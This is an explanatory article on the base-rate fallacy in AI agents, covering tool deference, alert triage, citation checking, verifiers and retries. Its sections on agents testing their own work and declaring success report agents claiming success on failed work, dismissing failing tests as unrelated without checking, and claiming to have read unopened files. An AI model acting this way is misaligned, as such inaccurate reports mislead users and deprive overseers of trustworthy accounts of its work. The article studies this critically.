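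The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. It used one small model, and the search and Python conditions had different questions and different training methods. The model also started out more confident about mathematics, so its confidence had more room to drop. An agent that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident. Python may also lose its advantage when it returns a wrong result without an error message, as with the altered outputs in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

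### Misleading results compared with no results

An agent that could recognize and ignore bad evidence would do about as well with misleading search results as with none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by changing only what the tool returned, keeping the agent, prompt and available actions the same. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Trivia scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

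| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia with search | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, trivia with search | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact-checking with search | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o answered about half of the trivia questions correctly from memory, but almost none after its search returned misleading pages. Both models are now old, and the GPT-4o test had only 100 questions.

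Deference does not account for all of this damage. The misleading trivia results were mostly passages about something else, which may not have contained a wrong answer for the model to adopt. GPT-4o averaged 7.8 steps out of a maximum of 8, so it was probably still looking for something better when it ran out. Searching on without ever falling back on what it knows is a different problem for an agent than believing the first page it reads.

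When the misleading pages were about closely related topics, Qwen's trivia score was 9.5, still well below its score with no results. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate, it scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it scored with accurate results throughout. An agent can therefore recover from one bad result if it then finds good ones. Expressing doubt did not help, as Qwen's runs were more likely to fail when the first step contained more hedging. This fits the reasoning of the Qwen3 models that noted a conflict but still gave the tool's answer.

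### Is it rational to trust the tool?

The natural defence of these agents is that tools are usually right. Suppose that a model's own answer is right with probability *a*, the tool's answer is right with probability *t*, and their errors are independent. If the two answers differ, at most one is right, and the odds that it is the tool's are

*t* × (1 − *a*) to *a* × (1 − *t*).

These odds favour the tool whenever *t* is greater than *a*. The models in Yang and colleagues' study answered about 55% of the search questions correctly on their own. If web searches normally lead to the right answer 95% of the time, the odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of the search. The odds favour the tool even more for arithmetic, because Python makes far fewer mistakes than a language model.

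An override rate can't refute this defence by itself. Like a false-positive rate, it is measured only on cases where the answer is known, in this case those where the tool is wrong. Reading a 56% override rate as the chance that a search will mislead an agent is a mistake much like the inverse fallacy. If 1% of returns are wrong, an agent that always defers is right 99% of the time. Scepticism can also introduce errors. A prompt telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced adoption, but it also made the models less accurate when the results were correct.

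Some of the override results are compatible with sensible behaviour. In one of Yang and colleagues' further tests, a sub-agent read a long document and reported on it, and the agent used the report to answer multiple-choice questions. The override rate was 91.9%. But the agents couldn't see the document, and without the report they picked the correct answer from four options only 40% of the time, so they had good reason to believe the report.

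Deferring to the search is harder to defend in the Laika example. If a model is 99% sure of a fact and a search is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer. A rational agent would therefore defer less on facts it knows well and on facts that can't have changed since its training. Yet the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for facts that change quickly. Deference could still be defended, because an altered search could return several websites that supported the false answer and none that contradicted it. The agents had no way to know that one editor had rewritten all the pages, and if that kind of agreement is right 99.9% of the time, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the search.

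The defence also assumes that an agent can tell when its own answer is better than the tool's. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) give some reason to question this in *Nudgeability*. They inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt into the reasoning of nine open-weight models, just before each model chose whether to answer or call a tool. The typical model called the tool more often after doubt than after confidence, by about 21 percentage points. But only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning that the model called the tool when it couldn't solve the problem alone or answered directly when it could. Choosing at random which decisions to change would have done almost as well. The doubts were artificial and came before the tool had returned anything, so this is only indirect evidence about how models treat a result they already have.

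Trust in a usually reliable tool explains deference least well when the output is visibly wrong. A negative product of two positive numbers must be wrong, however rarely Python fails, yet models still adopted some outputs with the wrong sign. Such trust also doesn't explain the missing warnings. An agent with good reason to prefer the tool's answer can still mention that its own calculation gave a different result, so that the user can check.

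## Alerts about rare events

The rarer a condition is, the larger the error the inverse fallacy can cause. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving about ten records. If each event consists of ten records, the network has 100,000 events a day, and the base rate of intrusions is 2 in 100,000.

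Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Each day it raises 2 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so an alarm is right about 2% of the time. Someone who mistook the detector's perfect sensitivity for its predictive value would believe every alarm, and would treat about 50 innocent events as attacks for every real one. For two thirds of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while still catching half of the intrusions.

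Higher sensitivity does little to improve the predictive value. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, increasing the sensitivity from 70% to 100% raises the predictive value only from 58% to about 66%. When nearly all alarms are false, the sensitivity exceeds the predictive value by a factor of roughly the false-positive rate divided by the base rate.

People may also become too distrustful of alerts. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (the later journal version) cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, but that a detector is useless if everyone ignores its signals.

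Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, ran into this problem with a classifier for malicious Windows commands. In testing, an average of 99.8% of the commands it flagged were malicious. On live commands from clients, it raised far more false alarms than Stamp expected, and Stamp blamed the base rate. The 99.8% did measure predictive value, but for a dataset that Stamp had balanced by generating extra malicious examples.

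### Language models that check citations

A language model that sorts items into suspicious and innocent is itself a detector. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could spot fabricated entries in bibliographies. Some of the fakes were real papers with the wrong authors or venue, and others were entirely invented. The researchers measured each model's detection rate (its sensitivity) and false-positive rate, then calculated how often a flag would be right if 2% of citations were fabricated. The table applies their rates to 10,000 citations, 200 of them fabricated.

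| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 100 | 980 | 9.3% |
| Lookup of the paper's identifier (DOI) | 21.8% | 4.3% | 44 | 421 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16.3% |

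GPT-5.1 catches many more fakes than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its flags are less than half as reliable because it wrongly flags four times as many real citations. The DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, but it catches so few fakes that its flags are no more reliable than Flash's. The ranking depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. A different base rate would change every figure in the last column but not their order.

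The 2% is an estimate. An audit found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. The share of individual citations that are fabricated must be lower. At a base rate of 0.5%, a flag from Opus 4.7 would be right 2.9% of the time.

These results don't show that any model committed the inverse fallacy. In the main test, about 54% of the entries were fakes, and a flag from GPT-5.1 was right about 71% of the time. The researchers used the 2% figure only in their calculation, so the models couldn't have taken it into account. But an editor who read GPT-5.1's detection rate as the chance that a flag is right would be wrong by a factor of 21.

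The accuracy of a model's stated confidence wouldn't carry over from the test either. Suppose that on the test, 90% of the citations it calls fake with 90% confidence are fake. Where the base rate is 2% and everything else stays the same, only 13% of the citations it calls fake with that confidence will be fake.

With access to databases, the models caught more fakes but also flagged more real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a citation-checking tool caught 99% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 43% of the real entries, about 3.4 times its rate without the tool. Kim and colleagues explain that models with lookups tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match. Each database lacks many real papers, so one missing record is weak evidence that a paper is fake.

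To measure how weak a flag is as evidence, one test queried three databases with a simple program and applied different rules to the same results. Flagging an entry when any database lacked it caught 83.5% of the fakes but also flagged 72.9% of the real papers, a likelihood ratio of 1.15. Flagging an entry only when all three lacked it caught 25.1% of the fakes and flagged 4.9% of the real papers, a ratio of about 5.

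An agent that flags a paper after one failed match could be committing the inverse fallacy by reasoning that because fabricated papers are usually missing from databases, a missing paper is usually fabricated. Or it may wrongly believe that the databases are nearly complete, and so underestimate the false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues recorded the models' verdicts but not their estimates of this rate, so the results can't distinguish the two errors.

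Results were better when Kim and colleagues' own program checked every entry first and sent only the unclear ones to Sonnet 4.6. This caught 99.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real entries, so at a 2% base rate, about 35% of flagged entries would be fake. Kim and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the test.

### Language models that triage security alerts

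In security triage, an agent reads alerts from other detectors and decides which ones a human analyst should see. The agent's base rate is therefore the share of those alerts that are real (the detectors' predictive value), and it varies widely. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry reports of 40% to 45%.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested triage in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Other software had already reduced about 420,000 events a day to fewer than 100 alerts. Of the 114 alerts Canale scored, 65 were about real attacks, so attacks were no longer rare by the time a model saw them.

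The models were Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4. For each alert, they read up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and services involved. They then answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and stated their confidence. An answer of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. Canale also tried a stricter rule that let flash-lite close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier software had given the alert a risk score below 0.9.

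| | No model | Flash-lite | Flash-lite, stricter rule | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching analysts per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Closed alerts that showed an attack (of 59) | – | 31 | 17 | 21 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert (of 39) | – | 17 | 11 | 12 |

The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also a third to a half of the alerts that showed them an attack. The stricter rule caught 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed, but it also led to 4.6 more false alarms a day.

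At most 59% of flash-lite's closures and at most 68% of Gemini 4's were right. If only 1% of the alerts had been real, the same error rates would have made 99.4% of flash-lite's closures right. The models behaved as if attacks were rare, although more than half of the alerts in the queue were real attacks. The prompt may have encouraged this by warning that "legitimate activity that looks suspicious is common" and listing examples such as nightly backups and travel.

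Canale measured outcomes, so we can't tell which inference failed. The models could have started from too low a probability of attack, underestimated the evidence, or been too willing to close an alert they considered doubtful. Invented evidence is a less likely explanation. *SIR-Bench* (2026), another test of security agents, suggests that when an agent dismisses a real attack, it has probably hallucinated or reasoned superficially. But Canale's models cited only events they had been shown, and on real attacks more than half of the events they cited were part of the attack.

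Canale reduced the damage by improving the earlier stages and sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Gemini 4 then lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict in three simulated periods, but it lost 4 of 23 in three new ones. In the first three periods, it still closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each attack had raised at least one other alert that reached an analyst.

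Other tests gave much better results but were too small to show how a model would handle rare attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted 100 alerts, half of them real, with 98% accuracy and no false alarms. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% would also raise no false alarms on 50 benign alerts about one time in 13. If one alert in 1,000 were real, only about 2% of that detector's flags would be correct. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's requirement of at most 1 false alarm per 100,000 benign events would take hundreds of thousands of such events.

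Even researchers' labels can hide this problem. *SIR-Bench* calls the share of benign alerts that an agent correctly dismisses a "precision proxy", but this share is the specificity, whereas precision is another name for predictive value. The same paper estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. If 1% of alerts were real attacks, only 3% to 4% of the alerts that these analysts escalated would be real.

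A model can also do worse than chance at deciding which alerts matter. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model that ranked 47,064 groups of alerts, about 3% of which contained attacks, for analysts who could review a quarter of them. The quarter it ranked highest included 6.0% of the attack groups. A random quarter would have included about 25%, and ranking the groups by their number of alerts included 42.4%. The model was given only the type of alert and a rough count, so it may have ranked the groups by how threatening the alerts sounded.

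### Empty searches and innocent explanations

Treating an all-clear as proof is the same kind of mistake as trusting every alarm. When a condition is rare, this mistake is hard to notice because nearly every all-clear is right. On Axelsson's network, a broken detector that never fired would be right 99.998% of the time, but its all-clears would be worthless as evidence because it would give them whether or not anything was wrong.

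In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found agents relying on evidence almost this weak. They built ALERT-BENCH, a set of 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack on a company network, of which 225 (18%) were about the attack. GPT-4.1, now an old model, could search the network's records before dismissing or escalating each alert. The researchers tested five ways of organizing its reasoning, from a single pass with a few searches to elaborate self-checking. Every version missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the simplest one did best.

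The agents were far more likely to dismiss an attack alert when their searches found nothing. A version called ReAct, which chooses each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. Across all five versions, the agents made 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones after finding nothing. Attack alerts therefore made up 18.4% of these dismissals, almost exactly their share of all alerts, so finding nothing was not evidence that an alert was harmless.

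An agent commits the inverse fallacy when it reasons that "a harmless event would leave no further trace, and I found no trace, so the event is harmless." But a wrong dismissal doesn't prove that the agent reasoned this way. An agent that correctly ignored the empty search would still put the chance of an attack at about 18%, and might close the alert because the event was probably harmless. Tsegai and colleagues could see what the agents searched for and decided, but didn't ask them for probabilities.

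An innocent explanation can mislead in the same way. The traffic in an alert may be exactly what a nightly backup would produce. But if someone stealing data would produce the same traffic, it isn't evidence for either explanation. The agent needs to find something that would differ between them, such as whether a backup was scheduled.

The agents became less accurate when they reconsidered the same evidence. One version reviewed its own decisions and corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79. Most of these 95 changes turned dismissals into escalations, and in 74 of them the agent had found no new records. Another version asked itself verification questions and corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132, changing verdicts in each direction about equally often.

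The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert might never be looked at again. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

Information about the detectors would have helped more than any of these reasoning methods. In this sample, two rules that fire on web-server errors had raised 220 alerts, all about the attack. An agent that knew those rules' predictive values could have caught 98% of the attack alerts without searching. The agents didn't have these values, and the rules would be less reliable on a network where harmless web errors also set them off.

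Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. The design changed several things at once, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from no longer treating an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless.

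### Combining successive checks

An alarm about a rare event is often only a reason to look further. Suppose a company examines 10,000 logins, 100 of them by intruders, using a detector with the same error rates as Schnell's essay detector. As with the essays, an alarm is right 16% of the time. The agent then checks whether the login came from an unfamiliar device, which is true of 90% of intruders and 10% of legitimate users, a likelihood ratio of 9.

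| What the agent knows | Intruders | Legitimate users | Chance of an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| The detector flagged the login | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| It was flagged and the device is unfamiliar | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% |
| It was flagged but the device is familiar | 9.5 | 445.5 | 2% |

The unfamiliar device raises the agent's odds from 19:99 to 171:99, or a probability of 63%. Each step starts from the result of the previous one. An agent that committed the inverse fallacy at each step would estimate 95% after the alarm and 90% after the device check, so its confidence would fall even though the evidence had become stronger.

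A familiar device lowers the chance of an intruder from 16% to 2%, which is still twice the original 1%. If the agent treated a familiar device as proof of innocence, it would dismiss one in ten of the intruders the detector had caught. An empty search result would leave the chance at 16% if it were equally likely for intruders and legitimate users.

### When checks share their errors

The 63% figure depends on the errors of the two checks being independent. Suppose some of the false alarms come from employees travelling with a new laptop. The unusual location sets off the detector, and the device check always finds an unfamiliar device. For the other false alarms, the device check is still wrong 10% of the time.

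| Share of false alarms caused by travellers | Legitimate users who fail both checks | Chance of an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 63% |
| 10% | 94 | 48% |
| 20% | 139 | 38% |
| 50% | 272 | 24% |

Testing the device check by itself would hardly reveal the problem. If travellers cause 20% of the false alarms, and the check wrongly flags 10% of other legitimate users, its overall false-positive rate is still only 11%. A developer has to measure the second check on cases the first has flagged, because that is where the agent will use it.

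The five versions of the agent in ALERT-BENCH shared errors like this. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about 9 if they had missed attacks independently.

Asking several language models for a verdict can create the same false sense of security. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They summarized the overlap in the judges' errors with this formula, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors:

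effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These equivalent numbers describe how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, not the probability that a unanimous verdict is right.

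Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. But in Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight ones, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were less accurate. A majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

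A second AI judge may not be independent of the first, even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. The two kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other helped little. For the suspicious login, asking the employee whether they are travelling would probably add more information than having a second model read the same log.

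## Passed tests and verifier verdicts

When a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, a verifier has accepted its work. The base rate is how often the agent succeeds at that kind of task, before taking the test results into account. Work that passes is therefore less likely to be correct on a harder task, even if the tests are just as thorough.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. An agent makes 1,000 attempts at easy tasks and gets half of them right. It makes another 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and gets 2% right.

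| | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | A pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Hard tasks | 19 | 49 | 28% |

An agent that treated the verifier's 95% as the probability that a passed solution is correct would be right on the easy tasks only by coincidence. On the hard tasks, it would overestimate that probability by a factor of more than three.

### Retrying until something passes

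Agents usually try again when a test fails. Suppose the agent now has 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and makes independent attempts at each until the verifier accepts one or the attempts run out.

| Attempts allowed | Easy tasks with an accepted answer | Hard tasks with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 68 | 87% |
| 5 | 969 | 297 | 79% |
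| 20 | 1,000 | 755 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 | 61% |

However many attempts are allowed, a pass is right 95% of the time on an easy task and 28% of the time on a hard one. But few hard tasks get an accepted answer when only one attempt is allowed, while with unlimited attempts they supply half of the accepted answers. Allowing unlimited attempts raises the number of correct accepted answers from 494 to 1,229 and the number of wrong ones from 74 to 771.

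When an agent doesn't know whether a task is easy or hard, its failed attempts are evidence of how hard the task is. In this example, a solution that passes on the first attempt is right 87% of the time. That falls to 53% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, and to 30% if it comes on the tenth. An agent that reports only the final pass leaves out this evidence.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a single task. If *p* is the agent's success rate, *τ* the verifier's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, the verifier accepts a share *s* of attempts, where

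*s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and the probability of ending up with a correct answer after *N* attempts is

(*τp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the predictive value of a pass, and the second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. More attempts raise the second factor towards one but leave the first unchanged, so the agent's success rate can't exceed the predictive value. On the hard tasks above, that limit is 28%, however much computing power the agent uses.

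### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this ceiling with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short programming problems for which other researchers had later written much larger test suites. They treated the original tests as the verifier and the larger suites as the truth. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier paper on repeated sampling, had already warned that unit tests can accept wrong code and reject correct code.

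Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. For some models, even a passing solution was less likely to be correct than a single untested attempt by GPT-4o, so retrying could never bring them up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts because, as in the example, the models solved the easy problems quickly and the hard ones remained. When the researchers set the penalty for a wrong accepted solution at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

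Iyengar presents a result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers measure different conditional probabilities. The 2024 paper by Stroebl and colleagues measures the chance that a passing solution is wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar measures the chance that a wrong solution passes, which rises, perhaps because strong models make subtler mistakes. On one of the same problem sets, the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, though they look opposite. If GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems and Vicuna 10%, and the tests accepted every correct solution, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing solutions would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

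Adding more verifiers may not help either. Iyengar studied eight language models' verdicts on answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing one randomly chosen judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, the same change made wrong answers less likely to pass. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

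### Agents that test their own work

A coding agent often writes the tests as well as the code. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well passing such tests indicates that the code works. They gave ten agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features to build in two to ten stages. The agents could run any tests they liked, and hidden tests determined whether each stage's new behaviour worked.

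| | Stages that worked | Stages that worked, among those where the agent's last test passed |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Previous stage had worked | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Previous stage had failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A pass multiplied the odds that the work was correct by only about 1.1. The base rate mattered far more. A pass was right 71% of the time when the agent was building on sound code and 25% of the time when it wasn't. The agents usually couldn't account for this, because they missed the earlier error in 95% of the stages that followed a failure.

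The tests may have been more useful than these figures show. If an agent keeps fixing its code until its tests pass, the tests can help remove many mistakes along the way, even if the final pass gives little information about whether the code is correct. But they can't catch a misunderstanding that the agent writes into both the code and the tests. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, and no earlier failure was to blame. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54% of these cases.

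The agents treated failures very differently from passes. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this in only 23 of those stages, by running the same test on the original code. 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test worked anyway, so a failure, like a pass, was weak evidence of whether a stage worked.

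Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, also found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed mistake. They asked ten models to review finished code, half of it wrong, and the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Each model's acceptance rate for correct code was at most 15 percentage points higher than its rate for wrong code. Approval from a reviewer that accepts 77% of wrong code therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2.

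An agent that stops once its tests pass could be committing the inverse fallacy, reasoning that because correct work would pass, work that passes is correct. It could also be overestimating how many mistakes its tests catch, or stopping without estimating anything. Neither experiment asked the agents for probabilities, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right.

### Declaring success

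Users often see only the agent's final message, which can report success when the work has failed. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents modified computer games that they couldn't run, so they relied on syntax checks, text searches and mock-ups. Of 617 failed attempts, the agents submitted 70% as complete, and in at least 31% they said their checks had passed or that they had verified the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes 56 claims in which an agent took an intermediate result, such as a successful build, as proof that a feature worked.

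Studies of false reports usually give the share of failures that the agent described as successes. A user reading a success report needs to know what share of such reports are true, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The table gives both shares for two studies. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent could claim, for example, to have issued a refund. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and checked whether they had opened every file.

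| | Runs | Runs that succeeded | Failures reported as successes | Success reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (Advani) | 9,876 | 82% | 36% | At most 93% |
| File review (Smyth and colleagues) | 1,140 | 32% | 53% | At most 47% |

The last column assumes that agents reported every real success, and would be lower if they didn't. Most of the gap between the two studies comes from their different success rates. If the customer-service agents had reported 53% of their failures as successes, about 90% of their success reports would still have been true.

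Agents can make these false reports without misreading a detector. The agents in the file-review study had a record of which files they had opened but still claimed to have read the rest. Agents that made these claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

In Advani's data, agents reported only 3% of failures as successes in telephone support, compared with 45% for airlines and 47% for shops. Telephone support was the only setting where the simulated customer could check the result independently, but Advani warns that, with only one such setting, something else about it could explain the difference.

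Advani also tried to detect the false reports automatically. Language models did little better than chance at distinguishing them from true ones, apparently because confident wording misled them. A simple statistical classifier that flagged 10% of conversations caught 72% of the false reports, but only half of the conversations it flagged contained one. Because only about 7% of success reports were false, even a flag with a likelihood ratio of 13 raised the probability that a report was false to only about 50%.

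### Asking agents about a passed solution

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers give an agent a solution that passed the verifier, along with the verifier's error rates and the agent's usual success rate, and ask how likely the solution is to be correct.

The closest study, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), asked models to estimate the probability that finished solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. Each model judged its own solutions. GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average probability of 73% when 35% were correct, Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% were, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% when 27% were. The models could read the code but not run it, so they had no test result to misinterpret. Their overconfidence shows that a model may start from an inflated base rate before it sees a passed test.

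Stated confidence can still help predict whether a solution will pass the tests. In *EET* (2026), two other models rated solutions out of 100. Between 64% and 93% of the solutions rated above 90 passed the benchmark's tests, depending on the model and the agent software, compared with 9% to 14% of those rated below 40.

The missing experiment would need a verifier with unequal error rates. If an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted solution is 43% likely to be correct. The agent's estimate would be 90% if it committed the inverse fallacy and 75% if it ignored its success rate.

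### Turning scores into decisions with E-valuator

Some verifiers give a score after each step an agent takes, and the developer must decide when a score is bad enough to stop the run. *E-valuator* presents a method that limits how often this decision stops a run that would have succeeded. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) call such a mistake a false alarm, so a positive result from this detector means failure, whereas one from the verifiers above means success.

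A simple rule is to stop a run whenever its estimated chance of success drops below, say, 10%. If the estimates are accurate, at most about 10% of the runs stopped at any given step would have succeeded. This doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs that would have succeeded but were stopped. Expecting that rate to be 10% as well confuses the two conditional probabilities. Repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate. If each of twenty steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the rule would stop 64% of the runs that would have succeeded.

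E-valuator needs a few hundred past runs with their scores and outcomes. It uses some of them to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the probability of failure from the scores so far. It then removes the base rate by rearranging the odds form of Bayes' rule:

likelihood ratio = (odds of failure given the scores) × (successful past runs / failed past runs).

If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier puts the chance of failure at 80%, dividing the classifier's 4 to 1 odds of failure by the prior odds of 2 to 3 gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

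E-valuator chooses a threshold using the successful runs it set aside. It finds the highest ratio each run reached. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, it picks a threshold that no more than about 10% of these peaks exceed, with a margin for the small sample. Because it uses each run's peak, the limit applies to the whole run, however many steps it has.

On a set of trivia questions with a limit of 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Using the verifier's raw scores instead stopped 84% and 60%, a ratio of 1.4. On mathematics problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with E-valuator while generating 84% as much text.

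The method controls the false-alarm rate but not the predictive value. The table applies the rates from the trivia questions to agents with different success rates.

| Runs that would succeed | A stopped run would have failed | A run allowed to finish succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 97% |
| 50% | 72% | 76% |
| 10% | 96% | 26% |

The guarantee still holds if the success rate changes, as long as successful runs keep producing the same kinds of scores. Harder tasks could also change those scores, if the verifier gives lower scores to successful runs that look less promising along the way. The developer would then need new runs to set the threshold.

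## From a probability to a decision

An agent can be right to investigate an alert that it believes is probably false. The best action depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be as well as on the probability that the alert is true, so you can rarely tell from an action alone how an agent read the evidence.

### The threshold for action

Suppose an agent must either investigate an alert or ignore it. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *F* the cost of investigating a false alarm and *M* the cost of ignoring a real one, and count the right choice as costing nothing. Investigating then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and ignoring has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. As Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, show, the two are equal at

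threshold = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The agent should investigate whenever *p* is above this threshold. If a needless investigation has a loss of 1 and a missed event has a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. If an alarm is right 16% of the time, *p* is well above the threshold. Investigating then has an expected loss of 0.84, while ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of 16.

The table compares how two agents use these costs to decide what to do after an alarm. The detector has the same error rates as Schnell's, and the base rate is 1%. One agent correctly puts the probability that the alarm is correct at 16%. The other commits the inverse fallacy and puts it at 95%.

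| Cost of a needless investigation | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Agent that believes 16% | Agent that believes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | Investigates | Investigates |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Ignores | Investigates |
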